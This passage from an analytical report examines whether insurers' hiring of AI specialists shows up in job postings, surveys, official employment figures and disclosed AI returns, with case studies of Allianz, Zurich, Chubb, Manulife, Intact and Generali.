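Sellers also repeated, without giving a source, a claim that British insurance job listings requiring AI expertise had risen by 70% in a year. Cueto's *UK insurance jobs demand more AI skills* reported that the figure comes from a single job board, iCAN Apply. The Insurance Cultural Awareness Network runs the board to connect people from diverse backgrounds with insurance employers.

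Cueto doesn't give the number of listings, so the 70% rise could be from 10 to 17 or from 1,000 to 1,700. The number would also grow if more insurers began to use the job board. "Requiring" is too strong, since the count includes jobs for which AI experience is only preferred. The increase is consistent with PwC's figures for Britain, but 70% is not a reliable estimate for the country's insurers.

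### Postings compared with headcounts

Job postings cover a longer period than the headcounts in Evident's two editions, and they show that demand for AI skills in insurance was already high in 2022. They can also show a change in employers' hiring plans months before new staff arrive.

| Measure | Coverage | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI postings (GlobalData) | Insurers worldwide | Last quarter of 2023, on a year earlier | −61% |
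| AI postings (PwC) | Financial services | 2023 | −39.7% |
| Active AI postings (GlobalData) | Insurers worldwide | 2025 | +50.9% |
| AI postings (PwC) | Financial services | 2025 | +77.4% |
| AI headcount (Evident) | 30 large insurers | Year to the 2026 edition | +32% |

Postings rose faster than headcount, which can happen because postings reflect new hiring, while headcount also includes existing staff. If an insurer with 1,000 AI specialists hires 300 in a year and loses 100, its headcount grows by 20%. If it hires 450 the next year and loses 120, its hiring rises by 50% but its headcount grows by 27.5%.

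Job postings and AI staff numbers can move in opposite directions. AI postings in financial services fell sharply in 2023, but core AI staff at banks grew by 4% in the five months to March of that year, according to Evident. Companies that advertised fewer AI jobs were still hiring more AI staff than they lost, or retraining existing employees. The rise in postings in 2025 may therefore overstate the strength of AI employment, since the fall in 2023 greatly exaggerated its weakness.

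Whether job postings suggest a shift towards AI staff depends on which jobs count as AI jobs. AI jobs made up 5.4% of postings in financial services in 2025, while AI staff are about 2% of employees at the insurers and banks that Evident covers. This difference could mean that companies are rapidly shifting towards AI staff, but if only PwC's developer jobs count, the share of postings falls to 0.65% and no longer suggests a shift.

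## Employer surveys and official employment figures

Employment in American insurance fell by 3% in the year to October 2026, although half of the insurers in a January survey had planned to add staff. Such surveys record employers' hiring plans and the skills they find scarce, but companies often hire fewer people than planned. Official statistics measure actual jobs, but the monthly totals for insurance do not separate AI specialists from other staff.

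### The Jacobson Group and Aon study

The insurance recruitment firm Jacobson Group and the professional services firm Aon have surveyed American insurers twice a year since 2009 about their staffing and revenue plans for the following 12 months. The January 2026 survey covered about 10% of the industry's employees, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Property and casualty insurers made up 77% of participants, life and health insurers 19% and reinsurers 3%.

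The Jacobson Group's *Q1 2026 Insurance Labor Market Study Results Indicate Ongoing Stability* (2026) reported that 50% of insurers planned to add staff, 43% planned to keep their staff at its current size, and 7% planned cuts. The 43% share, the highest in 15 years, drew the most attention. The Jacobson Group's *Insurance Labor Market Study Results* (2026) reported that by July, 49% planned to add staff and 11% planned cuts.

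| Plan for the next 12 months | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add staff | 55% | 53% | 50% | 49% |
| Keep the same number | 33% | 33% | 43% | 40% |
| Cut staff | 12% | 14% | 7% | 11% |

(Most of the 2025 figures are calculated from the changes that Jacobson reported.)

The share of employers planning to add staff has fallen in every survey since January 2025, though only by six percentage points in total. The share planning to cut staff has gone up and down.

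Jeff Rieder, who runs benchmarking at Aon, suggested that some insurers were "somewhat pausing" their hiring plans to see what AI would do for them. He also offered explanations that have little to do with recent AI, including a very profitable 2025 and productivity gains from new systems. According to *AI reshapes insurance hiring as job openings hit decade low* (Snape, 2026), insurers spent heavily on policy, billing and claims software between 2010 and 2023, and most of those projects are now complete. The published results do not separate these causes. Automation was the most common reason for planned cuts in both 2026 surveys, but only a small minority of companies planned cuts.

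Insurers have also overestimated how much their headcount would grow. In January 2025, property and casualty insurers expected to add 1.42% to their headcount over the year, but added 0.81%. In July 2025, The Jacobson Group calculated that headcount across all types of insurers would grow by 1.03% if they followed their plans. It grew by 0.21%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Insurers Plan Modest Hiring Growth As Actual Job Gains Fall Short* (2026).

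Staff turnover gives a rough idea of recruitment. In the July 2026 survey, voluntary turnover over the past 12 months was 7.6% and involuntary turnover was 3.2%. If those rates cover everyone who left, insurers had to hire the equivalent of about 11% of their workforce to end the year 0.21% larger. A year earlier the two rates added up to 13.5%, so insurers would have had to hire that share just to keep their workforce the same size. Recruitment across all jobs has therefore slowed, unless the workforce was shrinking by more than 2.5% a year back then.

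A general slowdown is compatible with faster hiring of AI specialists, because specialists are such a small part of the workforce.

### Technology and analytics roles

In both 2026 surveys, technology, claims and underwriting topped the list of jobs that insurers expected to add, though the order varied by type of company. In January, small insurers put claims and underwriting ahead of technology, while life and health insurers most wanted technology and operations staff, according to The Jacobson Group's *Q1 2026 Insurance Labor Market Study Results* (2026).

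Analytics was one of the areas where insurers were most likely to want experienced people. Entry-level demand was strongest in operations (46%) and claims (33%). However, Evident found that 25 of the 30 large insurers in its sample advertise AI internships. Such internships may be common among the largest companies but not at the average American insurer.

Evidence is mixed on whether technical staff are getting harder to find. Risk & Insurance's *Insurance Industry Poised for Modest Growth Despite Mounting Talent Challenges* (2026) described hiring in January as "markedly more challenging", because one in five companies said it had become harder, up from 14% a year earlier. Jacobson reported from the same survey that recruiting had become slightly easier in every job category. Both can be true if a growing minority of companies struggled while the average company found recruiting easier.

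By July, 18% of companies said hiring had become harder and 17% said it had become easier. Difficulty had risen over the year in only three of 12 job categories, including technology, where the increase was slight. Technology also replaced analytics as one of the three hardest types of job to fill, alongside actuarial and executive jobs.

These results are consistent with rising demand for AI specialists but are far from establishing it, because the published results have no separate category for AI. "Technology" covers people who maintain networks and billing systems, and "analytics" can include staff who prepare ordinary sales reports, so an insurer replacing its claims software would give much the same answers as one building a team of machine learning engineers.

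Predictions about which jobs AI will remove have an uncertain record. At the February webinar on the January results, Jeff Blair of Jacobson said accounting roles were "very likely to be displaced by AI". But in the July survey, accounting was one of the three areas where insurers were most likely to add experienced staff. Because that result concerns experienced staff, Blair may still be right about junior posts.

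### Official employment figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment each month from the payrolls of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. These account for about 26% of payroll jobs across the economy. Once a year, the bureau corrects its estimates against tax records that cover nearly all payroll jobs.

Insurance employment fell by 89,700 jobs (3.0%), from 3,007,500 in October 2025 to a preliminary 2,917,800 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Private employment as a whole grew by 0.7% over the same period. Employment at commercial banks also fell, but by a smaller percentage (1.9%). Insurance accounted for more than 90% of the net fall across finance and insurance.

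The decline has become steeper. Employment fell by 29,000 during 2025, the first yearly fall since the pandemic, according to Open Minds' *Insurance Carrier Employment Falls For First Time Since COVID-19*. It fell by about 72,900 in the 12 months to May 2026, according to The Jacobson Group's *June 2026* (2026).

The official insurance category covers agents, brokers and other firms that provide insurance services, as well as insurance companies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Carriers and Related Activities*. The Jacobson Group's *September 2026* (2026) collects the bureau's more detailed figures, which show how employment changed within the category.

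| Type of company | Change in employment, July 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Life and health insurers | −4.0% |
| Property and casualty insurers | −1.7% |
| Reinsurers | +3.6% |
| Title insurers, which cover disputes over property ownership | +0.3% |
| Agents and brokers | −1.1% |
| Administrators that run policies or benefits for others | −2.0% |
| Claims firms | −20.9% |

The 20.9% fall probably describes independent adjusting firms, because the bureau classifies each workplace by its main activity and normally counts an insurer's own claims department as part of the insurer. Independent adjusting firms take on extra people after big storms and let them go afterwards, so the fall may not be due to AI.

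A fall in business probably did not cause the wider decline in employment, at least at the start. Insurance output grew by 3.9% in 2025, and output per hour worked grew by 3.0%. AI may have contributed to the growth in output per hour, but that measure also grew by 5.0% in 2022, before insurers had much chance to use generative AI. The employment figures do not show why jobs were lost.

The official figures also don't show how many of the remaining jobs involve building AI. The bureau's industry page gives separate totals for five common occupations, including 97,600 underwriters in 2025, but none for software or AI roles. A few thousand new AI specialists would not noticeably change a total of 2.9 million.

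There is less evidence for Europe. *AI widens skills gaps as insurers fall behind on adoption* (Axling, 2026), an article in the British magazine Insurance Post, reported that headcount in financial services fell by 5% in 2025. That figure includes banks and investment firms, so insurers may have done better or worse.

### Why the survey and the official figures disagree

Jacobson and Aon found that insurers' headcount grew by 0.21% in the year to July 2026. According to official figures, employment fell over the same 12 months at both property and casualty insurers and life and health insurers, which together made up almost all the participants in the January survey. The inclusion of agents and brokers in the official total therefore cannot explain the difference between the survey and the official figures.

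The January survey's finding of a flat workforce across American insurers probably reflects its sample rather than the industry. About 90% of the industry's employees worked for companies outside the survey, and companies in the middle of layoffs may be less willing to answer questions about their staffing plans. Life and health insurers, which lost jobs fastest, were only 19% of participants. The official estimates also come from a sample and are revised, but that sample is far larger, and the bureau uses tax records to limit errors.

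This removes much of the apparent conflict with Evident, which reported a 2.2% fall in total staff at its 30 large insurers. The United States lost 72,900 insurance jobs, or about 2.4%, in the year to May 2026. The two percentages are close partly by luck, because many of Evident's insurers are European, several have large workforces outside the United States, and Evident's year may have ended some months before it published in June.

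The survey's results on hiring plans could be accurate even if employment at the largest companies is falling, because its headline percentages count each company once, whatever its size. Suppose each of ten insurers with 200 employees plans to add five people, while one insurer with 20,000 employees plans to cut 2% of its staff. More than 90% of the companies plan to grow, but the combined workforce of all eleven would shrink by 350.

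Large insurers are the least likely to plan to add staff. In January, 38% of insurers with more than 1,000 employees planned to do so, compared with 61% of medium-sized ones. By July, the share among large insurers had dropped to 28%, while 62% of those with fewer than 300 employees planned to grow. Evident's 30 insurers employ roughly 40,000 people each on average, so the answers from large companies are the relevant ones, although the survey counts any insurer with more than 1,000 employees as large.

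Hiring plans also go out of date. The January 2026 survey implied that insurers would increase employment by 0.91% over the following year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Insurance Carriers and Related Activities* (2026) put employment in the whole sector at 2,980,400 in January, and by October it had fallen by about 2%.

### Job openings in finance and insurance

Job openings in finance and insurance fell to about 138,000 in December 2025, the lowest monthly figure in a decade, compared with an average of 281,000 for 2025. Rieder said at the webinar that the December figure might be a sign that AI was beginning to influence hiring. Snape wrote that AI and new technology were "definitively reshaping" hiring.

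One month's drop in job openings cannot show that AI has reduced the need for staff. Openings fell by 120,000 in December, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), but rose by 184,000 in January, according to the Bureau's next release (2026). In April they fell by 135,000, according to Gabriel's *US Job Openings Highest since Nov 2024* (2026). AI could not have removed the need for 120,000 people in December and restored it in January. Such large monthly changes are more likely to come from the timing of recruitment budgets and the small number of employers behind each estimate. Later in the year openings reached 443,000, according to the headline of Sellers's article on insurers that keep cutting staff.

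The longer decline from the 2022 peak is harder to dismiss, and AI may have played some part in it. But the decline began when few financial companies were using generative AI for everyday work.

Insurance makes up only about 44% of employment in finance and insurance, so banks and investment firms may account for many of these movements. The number of openings is also a poor guide to hiring. The Jacobson Group's *February 2026* (2026) reports that monthly hires averaged 2.1% of employment in 2025, slightly above the 2.0% of 2024, even though openings were at their decade low at the end of 2025.

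The official figures for openings do not separate AI jobs from others, so an increase in AI vacancies can easily go unnoticed in a total that changes by more than 100,000 in a month. PwC's count of AI postings in financial services rose by 77.4% in 2025, the year that ended with that low in openings.

### Surveys on AI skills and progress

Insurers report a shortage of AI skills. In a GlobalData poll of 113 people, lack of AI expertise was the second most cited obstacle, but the sample is too small to make that ranking reliable. Even in a random sample of that size, an answer chosen by 20% of people has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the second-place obstacle could easily be first or fourth among insurers in general.

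A shortage can also mean different things. One company may have advertised for months without finding a suitable engineer, another may never have tried to hire one, and a third may have plenty of engineers but need underwriters who understand what the models do. All three would choose "lack of expertise" in a poll, but only the first would show up as unfilled demand for specialists.

A KPMG report on American insurance chief executives describes preparing a workforce for AI as a mixture of hiring, retraining existing staff and reorganising. A survey in which executives report a shortage of AI skills therefore gives little indication of how many specialists they will recruit.

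Answers about AI also depend on who is asked. The asset manager BlackRock surveyed 463 insurance investment professionals in 31 countries for *Different by Design* (2026). Among top executives, 73% said their company had at least one "scaled" use of AI, meaning one that had gone beyond a trial, compared with 51% of other respondents. This 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 100 of the 463 respondents were top executives, the margin of error on the gap would be about ten points.

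Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026) presented this as a difference between top executives and the managers below them. That is plausible, since chief executives hear about AI projects from people who want funding for them, and some may count a promising trial as a finished product. The other respondents may also simply know less about what happens outside their own department. BlackRock's *Global Insurance Report* (2025), the previous edition, listed them as managing directors, directors and vice-presidents in investment roles. BlackRock found that AI adoption in 2026 was most advanced in underwriting, claims and compliance, so someone who manages an insurer's bond portfolio could be unaware of a claims tool that thousands of colleagues use every day.

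The two groups may also work for different companies. If more of the top executives came from insurers that are ahead in AI, a gap would appear even if everyone answered accurately. Asking an executive and a claims manager at the same insurer would show whether this explains the gap.

An insurer can use AI at scale without hiring the people who built it. BlackRock also found that insurers increasingly rely on outside partners for technology, as they have long done for investment management. An insurer that buys a claims tool from a supplier could move from the 49% to the 51% without employing any more AI specialists.

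## What individual insurers report about hiring, job cuts and returns

Of the 30 insurers in Evident's index, only Manulife, Intact and Generali publish a company-wide figure for what AI earns or saves them. Each figure is small compared with the company's profit, and none of these insurers is in the top five for AI talent. Allianz, which has the largest AI staff, describes its uses of AI at length but gives no such total. Chubb says it needs engineers, and it also plans to cut its workforce by a fifth.

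### Allianz

Allianz's AI staff is 28% larger than AXA's, and the company has more than 900 registered uses of AI. In Allianz's announcement, Mousavizadeh cited these uses as evidence of "real world application at scale".

Allianz's 900 registered uses can include ideas that nobody has built yet. The company registers each use early and then manages it from the idea stage through design, launch and monitoring, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

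The AI Run, Allianz's 12-week generative AI course, reached almost all of its employees, but "reached" could include people who attended only one session. Allianz's *AI at Work* adds that another programme has supported more than 35,000 employees in data literacy and analytics, and that staff have created more than 30,000 AI agents on an internal platform for experiments. None of this shows that Allianz recruited more specialists.

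Allianz has explained one of its tools, the food-spoilage system Nemo, in unusual detail. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* dates the launch in Australia to July 2025, rather than the November that Sellers gave. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a home in Adelaide for 20 hours, and the owner files an online claim for A$250 of spoiled food. Nemo then works as follows:

1. A planner agent starts the process, while a cyber agent oversees data security.
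2. A coverage agent checks that the policy covers food spoiled in severe weather.
3. A weather agent checks that there was a storm that matches the claim.
4. A fraud agent looks for signs of fraud.
5. A payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner.
6. An audit agent reviews the process and summarises the other agents' decisions.
7. An employee reads the summary and decides whether to pay.

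The agents finish in less than five minutes, but the whole claim can still take hours or up to a day. Most of the remaining time is probably spent waiting for the employee. Much of the old delay was waiting too, because claims teams prioritized more complex claims after a disaster. The 80% cut in processing time that Allianz reports for Nemo therefore doesn't measure how much work it saved. The percentage also depends on the starting point, which is "four days or more" in one Allianz account and about seven days in the other. A fall to one day is a 75% cut from four days and an 86% cut from seven.

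Nemo handles claims of up to A$500, so even 10,000 of them would cost Allianz no more than A$5 million, a tiny sum for a group with an operating profit of 17.4 billion euros in 2025. Nemo is probably most valuable as a template. Allianz launched it in under 100 days and is exploring similar systems for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage.

Allianz gives AI more authority in some other products. In German pet insurance, it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, and staff handle the cases where the system is uncertain. Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, says keeping a human involved is a core principle across all the company's AI, but handling uncertain cases involves staff much less than approving every payment would.

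### Zurich

Of all the insurers in the index, Zurich best fits the idea that AI recruitment and success go together. It climbed from 12th to fourth overall, the biggest rise of the year, and from 17th to seventh for talent.

Zurich's AI staff grew 1.6 times as fast as the index average, according to Insurance Journal. If that average is the 32% Evident reported for the 30 insurers combined, Zurich's AI staff grew by about 51% in a year. Sellers (2026) reported in *Allianz leads the pack as insurers race to turn AI investment* that development roles make up 44% of Zurich's AI staff. This is consistent with Evident's finding that composite insurers, which include Zurich, and reinsurers drove the growth in development roles.

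It is unclear how many of the new specialists were hired externally. Zurich's AI prototyping internships bring in new people. It has also put £1.3 million into a British AI apprenticeship programme, but companies can use apprenticeships to retrain existing employees as well as to recruit.

Staff numbers were only part of the reason for Zurich's climb. Insurance Edge reported that the company also disclosed more AI uses with measured outcomes, and that its innovation rank rose from 15th to sixth. Zurich now has a set of generative AI tools, ZurichIQ, in several countries. One tool helps underwriters follow the company's guidelines, and another helps claims staff check coverage and look for fraud.

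### Chubb

Chubb rose from eighth to third for talent shortly after it announced one of the largest planned job cuts in the industry. In an investor presentation published on 8 December 2025, Chubb (2025) said it planned to reduce headcount by about 20% over three to four years. It had about 43,000 employees at the time, according to *Chubb to cut up to 20% of workforce in 'radical' AI drive* (Araullo, 2025), so the plan implies about 8,600 fewer jobs.

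Chubb expects its digital transformation to affect about 70% of the organisation within three years. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) lists sales and marketing, underwriting administration and support, claims, and finance among the departments involved.

Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, explained the cuts in the company's annual letter, published in 2026. He wrote that technology and AI would entirely replace what people do in some businesses and make them more productive in others, and that companies that manage the change well would gain an advantage over competitors. He said Chubb would need "far fewer colleagues in many areas" but more in certain others, and that it would need several types of engineer to work closely with managers who know the business. He also argued that a more competitive Chubb would grow and so employ more people over time.

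Greenberg expects much of the reduction to come from natural turnover. A 20% cut requires the workforce to shrink by about 5.4% a year over four years, or 7.2% a year over three. In the Jacobson survey, 7.6% of American insurers' staff left voluntarily in a year. If Chubb's turnover is similar, it could reach its target without many layoffs, but only by leaving most vacancies unfilled. That would be hard because some of those leaving would be engineers it needs to replace.

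Financial trouble is not the reason for the cuts. In 2025, Chubb had the best combined ratio in its history, 85.7%, and record core operating income of just under $10 billion. According to Araullo, Chubb expects the programme to save the equivalent of 1.5 points on the combined ratio. Chubb's underwriting profit of $6.5 billion on a margin of 14.3% implies about $45 billion in premiums, so 1.5 points would be worth roughly $680 million a year. Chubb has not yet shown that AI can deliver these savings.

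Greenberg wrote that Chubb's combined ratio had been about seven points better than its peers' over almost any period, including the past 20 years. Most of that lead came long before Chubb's talent rank rose, so the record year does not show that AI staff made the company profitable.

Job cuts can improve a talent score without any recruitment, because Evident considers the share of AI specialists in the workforce as well as their number. For example, 900 AI specialists make up 2% of a company with 45,000 employees, but 2.5% after it cuts 9,000 other jobs. This effect probably does not explain Chubb's rise in 2026, since the company still had about 45,000 employees when Greenberg wrote his letter, but it could help Chubb in later editions.

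### USAA and AIG

The talent ranks of USAA and AIG reflect much more than recruitment. Evident divides talent into capability (the AI staff an insurer already has) and development (training, career development and hiring schemes). USAA ranks first for capability but 27th for development, and its overall talent rank fell from first to fourth.

Evident attributes USAA's strength to its ties to the American military, whose members and families it serves. Many veterans who join the company already have technical and cybersecurity experience. That may also help explain its low development rank, since a company with a steady supply of experienced applicants has less need for AI internships. USAA also runs a bank, so some of its AI specialists probably work on payments or loans rather than insurance.

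AIG rose from 23rd to tenth in the talent ranking, the largest rise of any insurer. Evident attributes this to AIG having "significantly stepped up" its AI training to support new tools across the business. AIG's chief executive, Peter Zaffino, also told shareholders that the company would speed up its AI strategy (Wells, 2026, *AIG CEO doubles down on AI strategy amid complex risk landscape*). AIG may have hired specialists too, but an insurer can rise in the talent ranking by training its underwriters to use a new tool, without hiring any engineers.

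### Job cuts that insurers link to AI

Allianz has reportedly planned to cut up to 1,800 jobs in its travel insurance division, just over 1% of the group's workforce, as AI replaces manual processes (Snape, 2026, *Are insurers cutting jobs before AI proves its value?*). ERGO, part of Munich Re, intends to cut about 1,000 jobs by 2030 as it automates traditional insurance tasks. The broker Acrisure announced in May 2026 that it would cut 2,250 jobs, about 11% of its staff, with cuts continuing through 2027.

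Chubb and ERGO are spreading their cuts over several years, so the cuts explain little of the 2.2% fall in total staff that Evident reported in June 2026. The planned cuts are better evidence of managers' expectations for AI than of its effects so far.

Snape asks whether companies are cutting jobs before they have seen the benefits. She cites research by Gartner, a technology research firm, on organisations that had tried or adopted systems that can run parts of a business autonomously. About 80% of these organisations had reduced their workforce. Those with strong returns had cut jobs at almost the same rate as those with modest or negative returns.

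The finding partly supports the critics. If companies waited for proven gains before cutting jobs, those with poor returns should have made fewer cuts. But a company may cut jobs to pay for technology that will take years to produce a return, or for reasons unrelated to AI. Gartner's comparison cannot distinguish between these reasons, and its sample was not limited to insurers.

Peter McMurtrie, an insurance consultant at West Monroe, argues for the cuts. He told Snape that insurers had been automating repetitive work for more than a decade and that AI lets them automate more kinds of tasks. He expects the most disruption in routine claims processing, customer service and underwriting support, and expects more of the remaining work to involve complex decisions and dealing with customers.

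Allianz's pet insurance is good evidence that AI can take over a large share of simple claims, but much weaker evidence for cutting a fifth of Chubb's staff, because Chubb gets 60% of its business from insuring companies, often against complicated risks. Generali has told investors that AI could eventually raise productivity in claims management by 40%. On a conference call in March 2026, an analyst asked how far away that was and what might hold it back.

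Greenberg wrote in the same letter that a "good portion" of the massive investment in AI across the wider economy would probably generate low returns, but he remains confident about Chubb's own programme.

### Returns at Manulife, Intact and Generali

Of the three companies that disclose returns, Manulife and Intact are Canadian and Generali is Italian, although Sellers describes all three as American. The companies define their figures differently, so the figures do not show which company gets the most from AI.

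| | Manulife | Intact | Generali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed benefit | C$300 million by the end of 2025 | Over C$200 million a year | €100 million a year |
| Share of annual profit (calculated) | About 6% | About 6% to 7% | About 2% |
| Target | Over C$1 billion by 2027 | Over C$500 million by 2030 | Over €350 million by 2027 |
| Talent rank in 2026 | 6th | 13th | 21st |

Manulife (2026) defines its benefit, in a footnote to a press release, as the sum of lower expenses, extra revenue from work that uses AI, reduced fraud and "growth absorption". The last term presumably means taking on more business without a matching increase in staff.

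Manulife reports its expense savings as a "run rate", which is the current level of saving converted into a yearly amount. If a tool that saves C$1 million a month goes live in December, the company saves only C$1 million that year but can report a run rate of C$12 million. A run rate is a reasonable guide to the following year if the saving lasts, but it can greatly overstate what the company has saved so far.

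Manulife's 2025 profit was between C$5.2 billion and C$5.4 billion, judging by the earnings per share and share buybacks reported in Manulife (2026). The C$300 million is just under 6% of that. Sellers treats it as the benefit for 2025 alone, but Manulife's wording, "achieved as of year-end 2025", could also mean the total since its AI programme began. If so, the benefit in a single year was smaller.

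Manulife reported C$600 million in benefits for 2024 from all its digital capabilities, including AI, according to finews.asia's *Manulife Reaps Benefits from AI Rollout*. That is twice its later figure for AI, so the choice of definition can change the reported benefit more than a year of progress does.

Intact has the most direct link between specialists and returns. It has more than 600 AI specialists and almost 600 models, which produced over C$200 million in annual benefit in 2025, according to Insurance Business' *Risk-based pricing and AI will decide P&C winners in climate change era*. That averages about C$330,000 per specialist, though one more hire would not necessarily add that amount, and the benefit also depends on Intact's data, computers and underwriters. The 600 include actuaries as well as data scientists and engineers, according to Coverager's *Intact scales AI, targets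 specialty growth*, so Intact's definition of a specialist may be broader than Evident's.

Reports differ on whether the C$200 million is a yearly benefit or a total. Insurance Institute's *AI disrupted UK's personal lines distribution* (2026) reported that Intact's AI investments "over the past decade" had generated more than C$200 million. Coverager's summary of Intact's annual report calls it a recurring annual benefit. The annual report is the better guide, and the yearly interpretation also fits the earlier figure in Quartr's *Intact Financial (IFC) Investor Day 2025 summary*, a recurring benefit of C$150 million a year.

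Much of Intact's return from AI comes from pricing. Balakrishnan (2026) wrote in *Manulife and Intact buck a global trend by reporting AI returns* that about C$150 million of the annual return came from pricing and analysing risk. Quartr gives the same amount for AI and data in general, so the share from pricing may be lower. Intact uses machine learning to help price more than 90% of its personal insurance in Canada and about 60% of its commercial insurance there.

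A benefit from better pricing is hard to verify because Intact has to estimate what its claims and premiums would have been under its older methods, which no outsider can observe. Intact could test a new model by pricing some policies with it and similar ones with the old model. But once nearly the whole business uses machine learning, few policies remain for such a comparison.

*Intact profit falls as U.K. business swings to loss* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that Intact earned C$720 million in the second quarter of 2026, down from C$867 million a year earlier. At those quarterly rates, Intact would earn roughly C$2.9 billion to C$3.5 billion a year, and the AI benefit would be about 6% to 7% of that profit. The benefit equals 0.8% of the C$25 billion in annual premiums that Intact Financial (2026) reported.

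Ordinary changes in claims can easily hide a benefit of this size. Intact's business in Britain and other international markets went from an operating profit of C$77 million to a loss of C$129 million between the same two quarters. That C$206 million drop is about as large as the whole company's annual benefit from AI.

According to Sellers, Generali's 100 million euros is a run-rate effect on profit from all kinds of AI. That is slightly more than 1% of Generali's 2025 operating result of 8.0 billion euros and about 2% of its adjusted net result of 4.3 billion. In *Full year 2025 results as of 31 December 2025*, the transcript of Generali's results call, chief executive Philippe Donnet said the company had raised its 2027 target for AI efficiency gains from about 300 million euros to more than 350 million.

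Savings from AI may not lower an insurer's total costs, because other costs can rise. On the same call, deputy chief executive Giulio Terzariol said Generali had improved its ratio of general expenses by about half a percentage point, out of the 1.5 points planned over three years. But the cost of winning new business had increased, partly because Generali was selling a different mix of policies and paying more in sales incentives. Terzariol said the company was "not 100% happy" with how its expenses had developed.

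Generali's combined ratio improved by 1.6 points in 2025, measured without discounting future claims. Donnet credited pricing, risk selection, dropping weaker business and better claims management. AI may have contributed to some of these, particularly claims management, but he did not say how much.

Most of the value the three companies describe is still a target. To reach their targets, Manulife has to more than triple its figure in two years, Generali has to increase its figure three and a half times over the same period, and Intact has to multiply its figure by two and a half by 2030. The figures may also leave out costs. Manulife's definition lists several kinds of benefit but does not mention subtracting the costs of salaries, software licences or computing. Sellers calls Generali's figure "bottom-line", which suggests that Generali has deducted some costs, though it is unclear which.

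Other insurers may earn as much from AI without publishing a figure. Christian Preece, Evident's insurance director, told Balakrishnan that insurers need extra governance and monitoring to measure their use of AI in numbers an auditor could check. He also suggested a cultural reason, since Canadian insurers are more willing to disclose individual AI projects. He expects more companies to publish returns as investors and analysts ask about the cost of running AI models.

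The three figures also do not follow the talent ranking. Intact fell from sixth to 13th in the 2026 edition, although its estimate of AI's annual benefit had grown by about a third. Manulife reports the largest benefit of the three and, according to Balakrishnan, increased its AI headcount by 41%. Three companies using different definitions are far too few to establish a pattern either way.

### The 65 disclosed uses of AI

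Evident also looked at individual uses of AI for which insurers had reported an outcome, 65 in total according to Sellers. Insurers reported productivity gains in 75% of them and higher revenue in 2%, which would be one use.

Invezz's *Is insurance AI just a cost-cutter?* (2025) reported that Evident's first edition had found no evidence of AI that generated revenue. *Insurance AI deployments jump 87% as GenAI and agentic systems expand* (Mixides, 2026) reported that 5% of the benefits reported in late 2025 involved revenue growth. The numbers are too small to show a trend. The change from none to 5% and then 2% could reflect one or two projects, or a change in whether Evident was counting benefits or uses.

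The figure for revenue is low partly because revenue effects are hard to measure. An insurer can time its claims staff before and after it installs a tool, but if sales rise after agents get an AI assistant, the cause could also be a price cut, an advertising campaign or a competitor's withdrawal. Manulife reports that one of its sales tools raised the repeat purchase rate by up to 5%, but that is the best result, not the average.

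The counts also give each use the same weight, so a chatbot that saves staff a few minutes counts as much as a pricing model that covers most of an insurer's policies. Intact's figures suggest that pricing and risk selection can be worth more than the productivity tools that dominate the list.

Insurers are disclosing more about their use of AI. Evident found that 20 of the 30 insurers now report an outcome for at least one use, eight more than a year earlier. Allianz, AXA, Manulife, Travelers and Zurich account for 48% of the well-documented uses. New announcements rose from 27 in the first quarter of 2026 to 37 in the second, which Evident described as a return to 2025 levels. Evident attributes some of the growth in late 2025 to insurers' greater willingness to talk about AI, so announcements can rise faster than actual use.

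Insurers choose which results to publish, and they have little reason to announce a failure. Even if all 65 published uses belonged to Allianz, they would be 7% of the 900 it has registered. The published uses therefore cannot show how often AI projects succeed. Some successes may also go unpublished, since an insurer with an excellent fraud model might prefer to keep it secret from competitors and fraudsters.

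Some published outcomes are weak evidence that even the project they describe worked. Mixides gives the example of Wysa Assure, a mental health app from the reinsurer Swiss Re, which Evident linked to a 31% reduction in depression among users and a potential 33% fall in claims. People often start using such an app when they feel especially bad, so many would have improved without it. The fall in claims is only "potential", so it should not count as a saving.

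Announcing good results can also raise an insurer's place in the index, because the leadership part of the score includes reported outcomes. That does not make the published returns false. Evident ranks Manulife first, Generali second and Intact fourth on leadership, while Chubb fell eight places to 19th despite Greenberg's enthusiasm for AI.

### Specialist staff and bought software

When insurers disclose returns from AI, they rarely separate the work of their own specialists from the effect of software they bought. Manulife, for example, is extending Microsoft's Copilot assistant to more than 30,000 of its roughly 37,000 employees. Its data scientists and developers will also build on a company-wide AI platform that uses Microsoft's technology and is still a pilot. Manulife says its developers have become 30% more productive with AI tools. Some of that gain may depend on in-house specialists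 who chose the tools and made them work with Manulife's systems, but other companies can buy the same software.

Allianz also combines its own staff with outside suppliers. It is developing AI agents for motor and health insurance claims in partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its employees can also request Claude or Microsoft Copilot for everyday work. Travelers, which ranks ninth for talent, is working with OpenAI on a voice assistant for claims.

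Greenberg's account of Chubb suggests that the credit would be hard to divide, even with care. He wrote that the "real story" is the combination of AI with other technology, data and redesigned processes. Suppose an insurer saves $10 million after it buys a claims model, hires 20 engineers to connect it to its systems and removes two unnecessary approval steps. The engineers may have been essential, but without the model they would have had nothing to connect, and the insurer could have removed the approval steps without the model or the engineers.

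Manulife's AI headcount grew by 41% while the company was also expanding its use of bought tools, so its C$300 million doesn't measure how much the additional specialists contributed. To estimate that, an insurer would need to introduce the same software in similar departments with different levels of specialist support and compare the results.

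## Whether higher-ranked insurers perform better

Insurers with more AI talent rank higher in the index, largely because talent makes up 45% of the score. There is much less evidence that they earn more. Evident reported in 2025 that higher-scoring insurers had lowered their expense ratios, but the finding covers only 22 companies and has several possible explanations. The 2025 underwriting results of four large American insurers did not follow their talent ranks at all.

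### How Evident calculates the score

Evident scores each insurer on four pillars and combines the scores using fixed weights, which Evident lists on its index page.

| Pillar | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 45% | Staff who develop and implement AI; training, career development and hiring schemes |
| Innovation | 30% | Research, patents, venture investments and open-source work |
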